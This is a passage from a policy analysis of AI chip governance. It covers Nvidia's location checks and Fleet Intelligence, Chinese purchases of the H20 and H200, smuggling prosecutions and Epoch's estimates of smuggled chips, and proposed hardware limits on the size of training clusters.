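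A developer that already trains on TPUs or Trainium has a much lower break-even point. If its software works on the rival's chips and they would arrive on time, the only remaining cost of switching is the $500 million for price and performance, so it should move the order once the chance of withdrawal passes 10%. Anthropic is the clearest example.

If Nvidia's chips enforced a cap on training, a developer planning a run above the cap would certainly be unable to use them for that run, but it would have to move only that run to other chips.

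The calculation assumes that only Nvidia's chips carry the feature. If a government required the same feature on every vendor's chips, buyers could not avoid the cost by changing vendors.

### China and the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip the company made for China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such functions. A bill then before the US Congress would have required location checks but not kill switches.

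H20 sales had collapsed before the summons, as Nvidia's quarterly results show.

| Quarter ending | H20 sales | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $4.6 billion | The US began to require export licences in April |
| July 2025 | None to customers in China | The US said in July that it would grant licences |
| October 2025 | About $50 million | Chinese officials discouraged purchases |

The July quarter ended four days before the summons, so US rules explain the initial fall in sales. But they do not fully explain why sales did not recover once licences became available. Parameter, a financial news site, reports that Chinese officials blocked domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews.

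Those officials may have feared the alleged features, but they also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the same regulator had told large companies to stop buying a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Officials had reportedly concluded that domestic chips were now comparable to the Nvidia chips that US rules allowed into China. This industrial policy motive would apply whether or not Nvidia's chips had back doors.

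Chinese AI developers seem to have been less worried than their government. The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026) describes a large grey market in which Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, often in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* adds that many AI laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips for training. A company that fears a kill switch is safer renting than buying, because the owner would bear the loss if the chips stopped working. But a company convinced that the chips were spying on it would probably not train its models even on rented ones.

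The H20 dispute is therefore weak evidence that buyers will abandon chips with governance features, and better evidence that a government can use suspicion of such features to keep its companies from buying them.

### The H200 approvals

In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. The US government would take a 25% fee on each chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

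*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that a congressional committee chair released in November. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If all had been H200s, they would have provided more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei had sold by the end of 2025. At about $30,000 each, they would have cost around $26 billion.

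None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In February, a Commerce Department official had told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Nvidia has since said that it halted H200 shipments to China. It may have shipped some chips between May and the halt, but probably few. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites an August 2026 Nvidia statement that its revenue from chip sales to Chinese data centres was near zero.

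The gap between approvals and deliveries is weak evidence of what Chinese buyers wanted, because either the US or the Chinese government could block a sale. In January 2026, for instance, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the H200 could not enter the country.

AMD offers a rough comparison, since the back-door allegations were about Nvidia. AMD's approved chips had not shipped by May either, which suggests that general restrictions mattered more than fear of a feature specific to Nvidia. But AMD reported selling about $390 million of its weaker MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025, soon after Nvidia's H20 sales shrank to $50 million. Chinese officials may have put more pressure on Nvidia's customers than on AMD's, but the amounts are too small to settle the question.

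### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted its own products before, while its main rival, AMD, did not. In 2021, gaming graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid computers to solve puzzles. In February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. In May it extended the limiter to newly made versions of three faster cards. Games still ran at full speed, and Nvidia offered miners separate processors that could not drive a display. AMD said it would not restrict mining on its cards.

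The limiter had little visible effect on prices. The RTX 3060 listed for $329, but it often sold for about twice that in 2021. Cards became affordable only in 2022, when cryptocurrency prices fell. Miners did care about the limiter, since they paid more for second-hand cards without it.

Nvidia did not obviously lose sales. Its gaming revenue rose 61% in the financial year ending in January 2022, and AMD's share of desktop graphics cards stayed at roughly a fifth. Few miners seem to have wanted the separate processors, which brought in about $550 million that year, or 2% of Nvidia's revenue.

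Miners eventually defeated the limiter. It no longer had a purpose after Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia left the limiter off its next generation of cards.

Mining software already ran on both Nvidia and AMD cards, so switching was much easier for cryptocurrency miners than it is for AI developers. Most miners still couldn't switch, because AMD's cards were scarce too. The shortage of AI chips in 2026 similarly makes it hard for buyers to leave Nvidia.

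The comparison is less reassuring for a cap on frontier training. Nvidia had said it wanted its gaming cards to go to gamers, so it could accept losing some miners. Frontier developers and the cloud companies that supply them are among Nvidia's largest customers, and some already have other chips, so Nvidia would risk far more by restricting them.

### Early reactions to the 2026 requirement

As of 4 December 2026, Nvidia's requirement that non-US neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence was four days old and had no start date. The clearest reaction so far comes from Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, the reseller with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that new US export rules were "another hurdle" and worried that they could end up "vilifying an entire region", but his company is willing to adopt Nvidia's tool.

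Those export rules also make other reactions hard to interpret. On 16 November, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that overseas data centres also need a licence if they supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the US government's usual scale, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

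The rules caused immediate disruption. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Nvidia told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. One cloud executive described "sheer chaos" because nobody knew how to apply for a licence. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company with a contract to supply ByteDance, was reportedly losing about $500 million in credit because banks doubted that its chips would arrive.

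Singapore's deputy prime minister said on 27 November that the government was talking to local businesses about the rules, and that he could not confirm the halt in shipments. The credit-rating agency Fitch warned that data-centre investment across Asia-Pacific would slow, according to the Korea Times. These reactions all came before Nvidia announced its own requirement. They also provide little evidence about whether buyers would move to AMD, because the licensing rules apply to advanced chips in general, not just Nvidia's. Comments from foreign governments on the Fleet Intelligence requirement are hard to find.

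Nvidia has been making demands that neoclouds may dislike more than location checks. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that neoclouds must give Nvidia a list of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates any chips. Nvidia can take the chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. It has also warned neoclouds to limit Chinese companies to 49% of their clients, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. If neoclouds accept such demands to get scarce chips, they will probably accept a free monitoring program too.

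Some neoclouds also depend on Nvidia for money. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* reports that Nvidia announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands. Nvidia also has an option to invest up to $2.1 billion in Australia's IREN, subject to conditions that include chip deployment. If either company fell out with Nvidia, it would risk this funding as well as its chip supply.

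Orders placed in 2027 may be more informative, particularly those from Europe. European neoclouds have to use Fleet Intelligence, but the new country-based licences do not apply there. TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia's announcement left these companies with unanswered practical questions. American neoclouds are exempt from using Fleet Intelligence, so if European neoclouds shifted orders towards AMD and American ones did not, monitoring would be a plausible cause.

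### Lost sales or a selling point?

Nvidia has argued that a kill switch would irreparably harm America's economic interests. Export Compliance Daily reports that some technology policy experts object even to location checks, because they could raise privacy concerns among customers and lead to more intrusive controls. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that US chip makers have also questioned whether tracking is feasible, but that objection is separate from lost sales.

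Buyers have reason to worry about more intrusive controls, because they keep their chips for years. In the $10 billion example, a one-in-five chance that the location audit becomes a licence with a 10% chance of withdrawal would add $100 million to the audit's expected cost. The buyer should still stay with Nvidia, but the expected cost would be about 12 times what it was without that risk.

Little sales data supports the industry's claim. The H20 is the most obvious example, but its sales fell for several other reasons. Nvidia also has few sales left to lose in China, where buyers have the strongest reason to fear American controls. The bigger commercial risk is probably in countries that can still buy Nvidia's chips but do not want to depend on Washington's approval to use them. It is hard to find public figures for orders Nvidia has lost there because of governance features. The Standard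 says a US bill requiring tracking could create new compliance costs for Nvidia, but gives no amount.

Supporters of governance features reply that some buyers will value proof that they are following the rules. According to IBS Electronics, a component supplier, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia must meet strict US security and reporting requirements in return for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By accepting these terms, the two companies have shown that they prefer chips with conditions to no chips, though they might prefer chips without conditions.

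Lenders may also value proof of compliance. Aolani's banks reportedly withdrew credit because export rules had put its chip supply in doubt, so a neocloud that could show where its chips were might borrow more easily. Nvidia also has a financial reason to prevent diversion. Tom's Hardware reports that S&P Global Ratings warned of a possible downgrade, partly because of allegations that restricted Nvidia chips were reaching China.

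Customers enrolled many of the 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence while it was optional, which suggests that they did not find it very burdensome. But they may have wanted it for maintenance. Lambda's chief scientist, quoted by Converge Digest, praised Fleet Intelligence for its early warnings of hardware failures and its reports on fleet health, and did not mention location.

Cloud customers also care about security. Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, said he had found only one neocloud that separated its customers' workloads well enough for him to consider using it. Such a customer wants to know, among other things, whether a neocloud's GPUs run approved firmware. Attestation could help the neocloud prove that they do, but a location check would not.

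There is even less evidence on how much protection against theft would be worth to a buyer, because public figures on how many AI chips thieves take from data centres are hard to find. Fleet Intelligence might help an owner trace a stolen chip, but only if the thief connected it to the internet with the software running. An expiring licence would be a stronger deterrent because the stolen chip would eventually stop working properly.

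## Would Nvidia-only location checks reach most smuggled chips?

Nearly every known case of AI chip smuggling to China involves Nvidia products, so location checks on Nvidia chips alone could reach most chips smuggled in future. They could do little about the chips already there, which may provide about a third of China's AI computing power. They also would not stop Chinese developers from renting Nvidia chips in other countries.

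### The main US prosecutions

US prosecutors announced at least seven cases in 2025 and 2026 over AI chips bound for China. The values in the table are hard to compare because some are for chips shipped and others for orders, payments or seizures.

| Case | Chips | Value | Route | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Aug 2025 | H100 and others | Tens of millions of dollars | Singapore, Malaysia | Two people charged |
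| Janford Realtor, Nov 2025 | A100, H200 | $3.89 million in payments | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged |
| Hao Global, Dec 2025 | H100, H200 | At least $160 million, including attempts | Singapore, Malaysia, Hong Kong | Owner and company pleaded guilty |
| Gong and Yuan, Dec 2025 | Nvidia GPUs | More than $30 million seized | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | Both charged |
| Super Micro employees, Mar 2026 | B200, H100, H200 | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted | Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one fugitive |
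| Zheng, Kelly and English, Mar 2026 | Maker not named | $170 million order, never completed | Thailand | All three charged |
| Earthmade Computer, Oct 2026 | A100, H100 | More than $300 million | Malaysia, Singapore | Owner charged |

Defendants in two of the cases have admitted guilt. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The $160 million in that case includes chips they only tried to export. Prosecutors believe roughly $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

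The largest case involves three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used the replica servers described earlier. In the indictment, prosecutors allege that two of them directed a Southeast Asian company to order $2.5 billion of servers (Associated Press, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, has pleaded guilty to four counts (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges and is due in court in May 2027 (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* describes an alleged route through a Thai company to Alibaba, which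 denies receiving the servers.

Most of the rest is allegation. In the newest case, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment alleges, for example, that Lui shipped 27 servers with H100s to Kuala Lumpur and that an associate soon told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China.

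Reports of the Janford Realtor case differ on how many chips got through. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, writes that the group exported 400 A100s and that agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s. Maruccia (2025), in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports that the H200s arrived. investingLive (2025) summarised the ALX Solutions charges, which date from August 2025. Later news of that case is hard to find.

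Other countries are prosecuting smugglers too. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, alleging that 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes.

### Are smugglers moving other vendors' chips?

Public smuggling cases involving AMD's AI accelerators are hard to find. The Thai order is a possible exception, because the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes the chip maker only as a California company, which fits both Nvidia and AMD. The sale fell through after that company tried and failed to confirm who would use the chips in Thailand.

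Two reports of chips reaching China and Russia concern products other than AI accelerators. *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'* (Shilov, 2026) reports that AMD blamed diversion for the availability in China of one of its restricted chips, which is used in radar. Fortune (2026) describes ordinary microcontrollers reaching Russia.

The lack of AMD chips in the 12 smuggling cases is only weak evidence that smugglers prefer Nvidia. At the end of 2025, AMD had supplied about 8% of the combined computing power of Nvidia's and AMD's chips. If smugglers had no preference and each case had an 8% chance of involving AMD, the chance of seeing no AMD chips in 12 cases would be 0.92¹², or 37%. Investigators and journalists may also look harder for Nvidia chips. But even if smugglers had no preference, Nvidia would account for about nine-tenths of the smuggled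 computing power, so location checks on its chips alone would still cover most of it.

One large exception is chips ordered from the manufacturer through front companies rather than smuggled as finished products. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites allegations that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC this way. The accelerators Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 provided as much computing power as about 700,000 Nvidia H100s. If most of them contain processors obtained through front companies, this route gave China about as much computing power as the smuggling of Nvidia chips did. Location checks on Nvidia products would not affect it, because it depends on whom TSMC agrees to manufacture for.

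### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch made two separate estimates and combined them.

The first estimate starts from the supply side. Epoch listed 12 alleged cases of diversion, all involving Nvidia chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and divided it by the share of smuggling that investigators probably detect. Epoch's central guess for that share is 25%. As a rough illustration, if half of the alleged total reached China, the estimate would be

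141,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 560,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch's median estimate from this method is 530,000. The result depends far more on the assumed detection rate than on any single court case. A 10% rate gives 1.4 million, and an 80% rate gives about 176,000. Epoch considers both rates plausible and based its central guess for the rate partly on how often investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud.

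The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where reselling restricted chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added chips that buyers arranged to import themselves. The median estimate was 700,000. The two methods roughly agree, but both ranges are so wide that their agreement only modestly supports the central figure.

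Earlier estimates are of the same order of magnitude. CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended the estimate to 2025. The table shows Epoch's comparison of the estimates, with medians and 90% intervals in H100-equivalents.

| Period | CNAS and ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
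| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

These estimates are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk built on CNAS's model and Epoch used part of it. They also cannot show what share of smuggled chips Nvidia made, because they rely on evidence about Nvidia chips. An earlier study from IAPS, another think tank, also limited its smuggling scenarios to Nvidia GPUs.

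### From denial to admission

For most of this period, Nvidia denied that its chips were being diverted. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), cites Jensen Huang's statements in May and November 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Nvidia also argued that smuggling was impractical because data centres are complex and the company does not support or repair restricted products. After Lui's arrest in October 2026, it called smuggling "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

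Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that would divert them, and blamed buyers further down the supply chain. He did not estimate how many chips were being smuggled.

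Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer. Epoch cites a report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that some or all of them never went to China.

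Huang testified that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections. He said that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that Nvidia got the impression Megaspeed did not want it to see all of them. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but is still investigating.

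The US government has restricted exports to Megaspeed without a public finding of guilt. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months, and the Justice Department took over in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

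### Why smugglers choose Nvidia

Server makers build Nvidia's chips into machines and sell these to cloud companies, resellers and other businesses, any of which may resell them. Hsu, for example, bought his chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says that a shell company or distributor in a third country usually imports the chips legally, then relabels them and ships them to China.

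Chinese buyers also prefer Nvidia's chips. CUDA is popular in China, TweakTown notes, so developers can use smuggled Nvidia chips without rewriting much of their code. In April 2025, the United States restricted both Nvidia's H20 and AMD's similar MI308, but smugglers still dealt mostly in Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the following months, and that the B200 was the most sought-after.

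Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips in their own data centres and rented out access, so few outsiders have had a TPU or Trainium chip to resell. But Anthropic is now buying TPU systems from Google, and other buyers may follow.

TPU sales will create more opportunities for diversion, but probably not many at first. The main buyers are large American companies that need every chip they can get. A smuggler would also find TPUs hard to sell in small batches, because they work best in large pods and need Google's compiler. The risk would grow if smaller cloud companies in other countries began to buy TPUs, or if a second-hand market developed.

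### The case for checking Nvidia first

Location checks on Nvidia chips alone would cover most smuggled chips at low cost. CSIS cites estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million and that the 100 to 500 trusted servers needed to time the chips' replies would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Epoch's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. If checks had stopped only a tenth of them, the servers would have cost at most about $450 per chip stopped, a small fraction of each chip's selling price. Audits and investigations would add to that cost.

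Location checks would also help because, in several cases, inspectors and suppliers had to trust paperwork and appearances. In August 2025, Super Micro's own compliance team recorded 2,107 servers that, according to prosecutors, were non-working dummies. A remote attestation check would probably have exposed them without a site visit. BIS has too few staff to inspect every data centre in person, and could use the results to decide which sites to visit.

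In most of these cases, though, the only warning would have been a missing report, because the smugglers moved the chips before anyone installed them. A check would therefore work best with a deadline for every chip sold to report from its approved location. A missed deadline still wouldn't prove diversion. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside connection for security reasons.

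CSIS also relays a concern that operators could fool the checks with proxies or artificial delays. This is a serious problem for checks that rely on internet addresses, but a much smaller one for timing checks that use a secure key.

Nvidia's current requirement to enroll in Fleet Intelligence would miss many of the schemes that prosecutors have described. It applies to neoclouds outside the United States, but Janford Realtor, Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Earthmade were all American companies, so they could have bought servers without enrolling.

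The requirement looks better targeted when measured by computing power. Super Micro's Southeast Asian customer and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list, or 89%. If both would count as neoclouds, the requirement covers the type of buyer behind most of the alleged diversion. The 89% figure may be too high, because investigators can find large schemes more easily than hundreds of small ones.

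### Chips already in China

New location checks cannot reach chips that have already been smuggled. Nvidia could release an update for older chips, but owners in China have no reason to install it and can run the chips without connecting them to Nvidia's service.

Many of these chips would also be difficult to verify. Epoch estimates that about 83% of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers and that Blackwells made up roughly half in 2025. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, 140,000 Blackwells would provide 350,000 H100-equivalents, or 53% of all the computing power smuggled by the end of 2025. Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation for the chips that provide the rest, so a scheme that accepted only attested chips would have missed nearly half the computing power, even if Nvidia had enrolled every chip at the point of sale. This gap should shrink as smugglers turn to newer models.

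### Would smugglers switch to AMD?

If only Nvidia's chips had location checks, some buyers of smuggled chips would probably switch to AMD. AMD sells to outside customers, as Nvidia does, and its MI355X is competitive with Nvidia's B200 when the chips are used in small groups. Chinese companies that bought the MI308 already have some experience with AMD's chips. A buyer that wanted a few hundred accelerators to serve a popular open model could probably manage the software.

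Replacing Nvidia's chips at the scale of recent smuggling would be much harder. Epoch's median estimate for 2025, 480,000 H100-equivalents, is about 40% of the computing power of all the AI accelerators AMD sold in 2024 and 2025. Matching that would take about 190,000 of AMD's MI355X chips, and that many could hardly disappear without AMD and its main customers noticing.

AMD's growth will make it easier for smugglers to switch to its chips. If AMD makes as many of its newest GPUs in 2027 as Morgan Stanley expects, and each is at least as powerful as Google's Ironwood TPU, smugglers would need no more than about a fifth of that output to match their 2025 volume. Most of these chips will go to a few very large customers, but the number reaching smaller cloud companies will grow too. Nvidia-only checks would therefore probably work well for a year or two, then become somewhat less effective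 unless AMD's chips had checks as well.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can train on chips without importing them. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries, subject to sanctions and limits on certain uses. In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

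Location checks do not show who is using a chip. CSIS points out that a chip in Singapore could serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same in both cases.

The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November 2026 addresses this gap by requiring a licence once an overseas data centre supplies companies based in China with more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. The department exempted buyers headquartered in the United States from its separate licences for exporting chips to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil.

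The limit is low enough to matter for frontier training. In 100 days, 760 H100s at 40% utilisation could complete a run of about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly half the compute of Huawei's Pangu Ultra run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would need about 19 times as many chips. A developer might split a larger job among several data centres, but that would make pre-training inefficient.

Enforcement will depend on knowing who the customer is. A Chinese developer could rent chips through a company registered elsewhere, much as smugglers use shell companies to buy servers. Customer and payment records would be more useful here than a chip's location. The customer lists that Nvidia reportedly demands from neoclouds could help if they are accurate and the government can see them.

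Few public estimates exist of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch's smuggling figures exclude it. Culper Research, a short seller, alleged in May 2026 that China accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the financial year ending in January 2026, through smuggling and Southeast Asian intermediaries. That would be roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Epoch's estimate for smuggling in 2025. If both figures were right, Chinese companies would be using far more Nvidia chips abroad than they smuggled home. But a short seller profits when a company's share price falls, so Culper's claim needs independent confirmation.

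### How much Chinese frontier training depends on these chips

The next table combines Epoch's smuggling estimate with its figures for Huawei's chips and the Nvidia chips that companies legally imported.

| Source of chips in China | H100-equivalents by end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 700,000 | 40% |
| Smuggled Nvidia | 660,000 | 37% |
| Legal Nvidia | 400,000 | 23% |

Including China's smaller chip makers would lower all three shares slightly. Over Epoch's full range, the smuggled share runs from about 20% to 60%.

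Frontier training probably depends on smuggled chips more than these shares suggest. H20s make up more than half of the legally imported computing power, and they are so weak that a large training run would need a huge number of them. Smuggled H100s and B200s are the same chips that American labs use. Huawei has trained large models on its own chips, but DeepSeek reportedly failed to do this with Huawei's chips and went back to Nvidia. According to CSIS, DeepSeek has used a mix of chips bought before the controls, restricted imports and smuggled hardware. Chinese developers rarely disclose enough to confirm how much of their training ran on each.

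Some buyers appear to want smuggled chips in large clusters. Quartz reports that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. An even split would put about 3,200 chips at each site. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about 73,000 H100s for 100 days, would need a much larger site or very good network connections between many sites.

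Changes in US policy could matter as much as smuggling. On 8 December 2025, President Trump approved H200 sales to China hours after prosecutors announced the Hao Global case, which involved the same chip (letter published by Rep. Amo's office, 2026). The Commerce Department later licensed chips for Chinese buyers. If those chips had all been H200s and had reached China, they would have provided more computing power than Epoch's central estimate for two years of smuggling. Location checks help keep chips out of China only while the US government wants them kept out.

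If the controls remain, checks on new chips would constrain Chinese developers gradually. The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about nine times what a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP requires, so a developer with enough of them could still complete one. A run ten times larger would need about 730,000 H100s for 100 days, more than the estimated stock. To match runs of that size, Chinese developers would need a continuing supply of smuggled chips, access to large clusters abroad, or many more chips from Huawei.

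## Could Nvidia's racks and networks cap the size of training clusters?

Location checks show where a chip is, but capping training requires limiting how many chips work together. Nvidia also sells the racks and links that join its chips, so it could build controls into those. It could probably record the size of many clusters of its own chips. Limiting their size would be much harder, because owners can buy network equipment from other companies and developers are learning to train over slow connections. Neither measure would affect Google's TPUs.

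### The two networks in a cluster

The scale-up network joins the chips in a rack so tightly that they work almost like a single chip. Nvidia's version, NVLink, connects all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack. Nvidia rates the sixth generation of NVLink at 3.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each chip, counting both directions. The previous generation reached 1.8 TB/s, which is 14 times the speed of PCIe Gen5, a standard connection inside servers, according to Converge Digest.

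The scale-out network joins the racks through network cards and layers of switches. For this network, Nvidia sells InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, and Spectrum-X, its version of the more common Ethernet. A port on its Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches carries 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 TB/s, in each direction. Inside a rack, NVLink 6 carries 1.8 TB/s in each direction, 18 times as much. Developers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack and use the scale-out network for exchanges that can wait longer.

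One rack is far too small for a frontier run. Its 72 chips, if they are Blackwells, have the computing power of about 180 H100s, so in 100 days at 40% utilisation they could complete about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 81 racks. A rule that confined every job to a single rack would therefore be more than strict enough to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP.

That margin will shrink as racks and chips improve. Nvidia's roadmap includes NVLink networks of up to 1,152 chips. If each chip were five times as fast as a Blackwell, one such network could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days without a scale-out network.

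### How a limit would work

In October 2023, the US government asked for chips with built-in training limits, which it might exempt from export controls. As an example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described a set of up to 256 accelerators with fast links to each other, but a connection of at most 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) to anything outside the set, in at least one direction. Without that cap, a set of 256 accelerators could send 25,600 GB/s if each had its own 800-gigabit-per-second port.

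In the "fixed set" that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the manufacturer would group the chips and authorise each one to connect only with the others. When a chip contacts another, it proves its identity with a secret key, and the two exchange data at full speed only if both belong to the group. The chips also test themselves for changes and stop working if someone alters the firmware or adds an unapproved chip.

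Repairs are awkward with a fixed set of chips. Chips and network parts fail regularly in large clusters, and the set would reject a replacement as unauthorized. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open problem.

In the second design, the "adjustable cap", each chip has a cryptographic identity and limits how many others it will communicate with, but the group is not fixed in advance. A regulator can raise or lower the limit by sending a signed instruction. The chips periodically check the current limit and reduce or cut off their connections if it has fallen.

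Limiting how many other chips each chip can communicate with would not by itself limit the size of a cluster. Chips can average their results by passing data around a ring, in which each chip communicates with only two neighbours, however large the ring is. To cap cluster size, the chips would also have to check that every chip in the ring belongs to the same approved group.

Encryption is one way to cap the size of a training cluster. Each chip would encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and an authority would issue decryption keys to a limited number of chips. A chip without a key couldn't take part in the training, even if it were plugged into the network. Encryption would also protect the developer's model from theft, which gives developers their own reason to want the hardware.

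Nvidia already has some of the parts.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Secret key in each chip and signed firmware | In Nvidia's GPUs since at least the H100 |
| Software that lists a cluster's devices | In wide use, under the operator's control |
| Encryption between chips | PCIe traffic on the H100, NVLink traffic on newer racks |
| Approved group stored in each chip | Proposal only |
| Enforced speed limit outside the group | Proposal only |
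| Cap that a regulator can change remotely | Proposal only |

Encryption between chips has advanced furthest. In April 2026, Ansari still described Nvidia's Confidential Computing as unable to protect jobs that use several GPUs. But Nvidia says that in its newest racks, Vera Rubin NVL72, it protects every processor and NVLink connection in the rack. A frontier training run would need the same protection across hundreds of racks.

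Ansari thinks limits in external network equipment are achievable in the near term, unlike limits inside the chips. He found no published analysis of how low the speed limit would have to be to stop frontier training without harming other large computing jobs.

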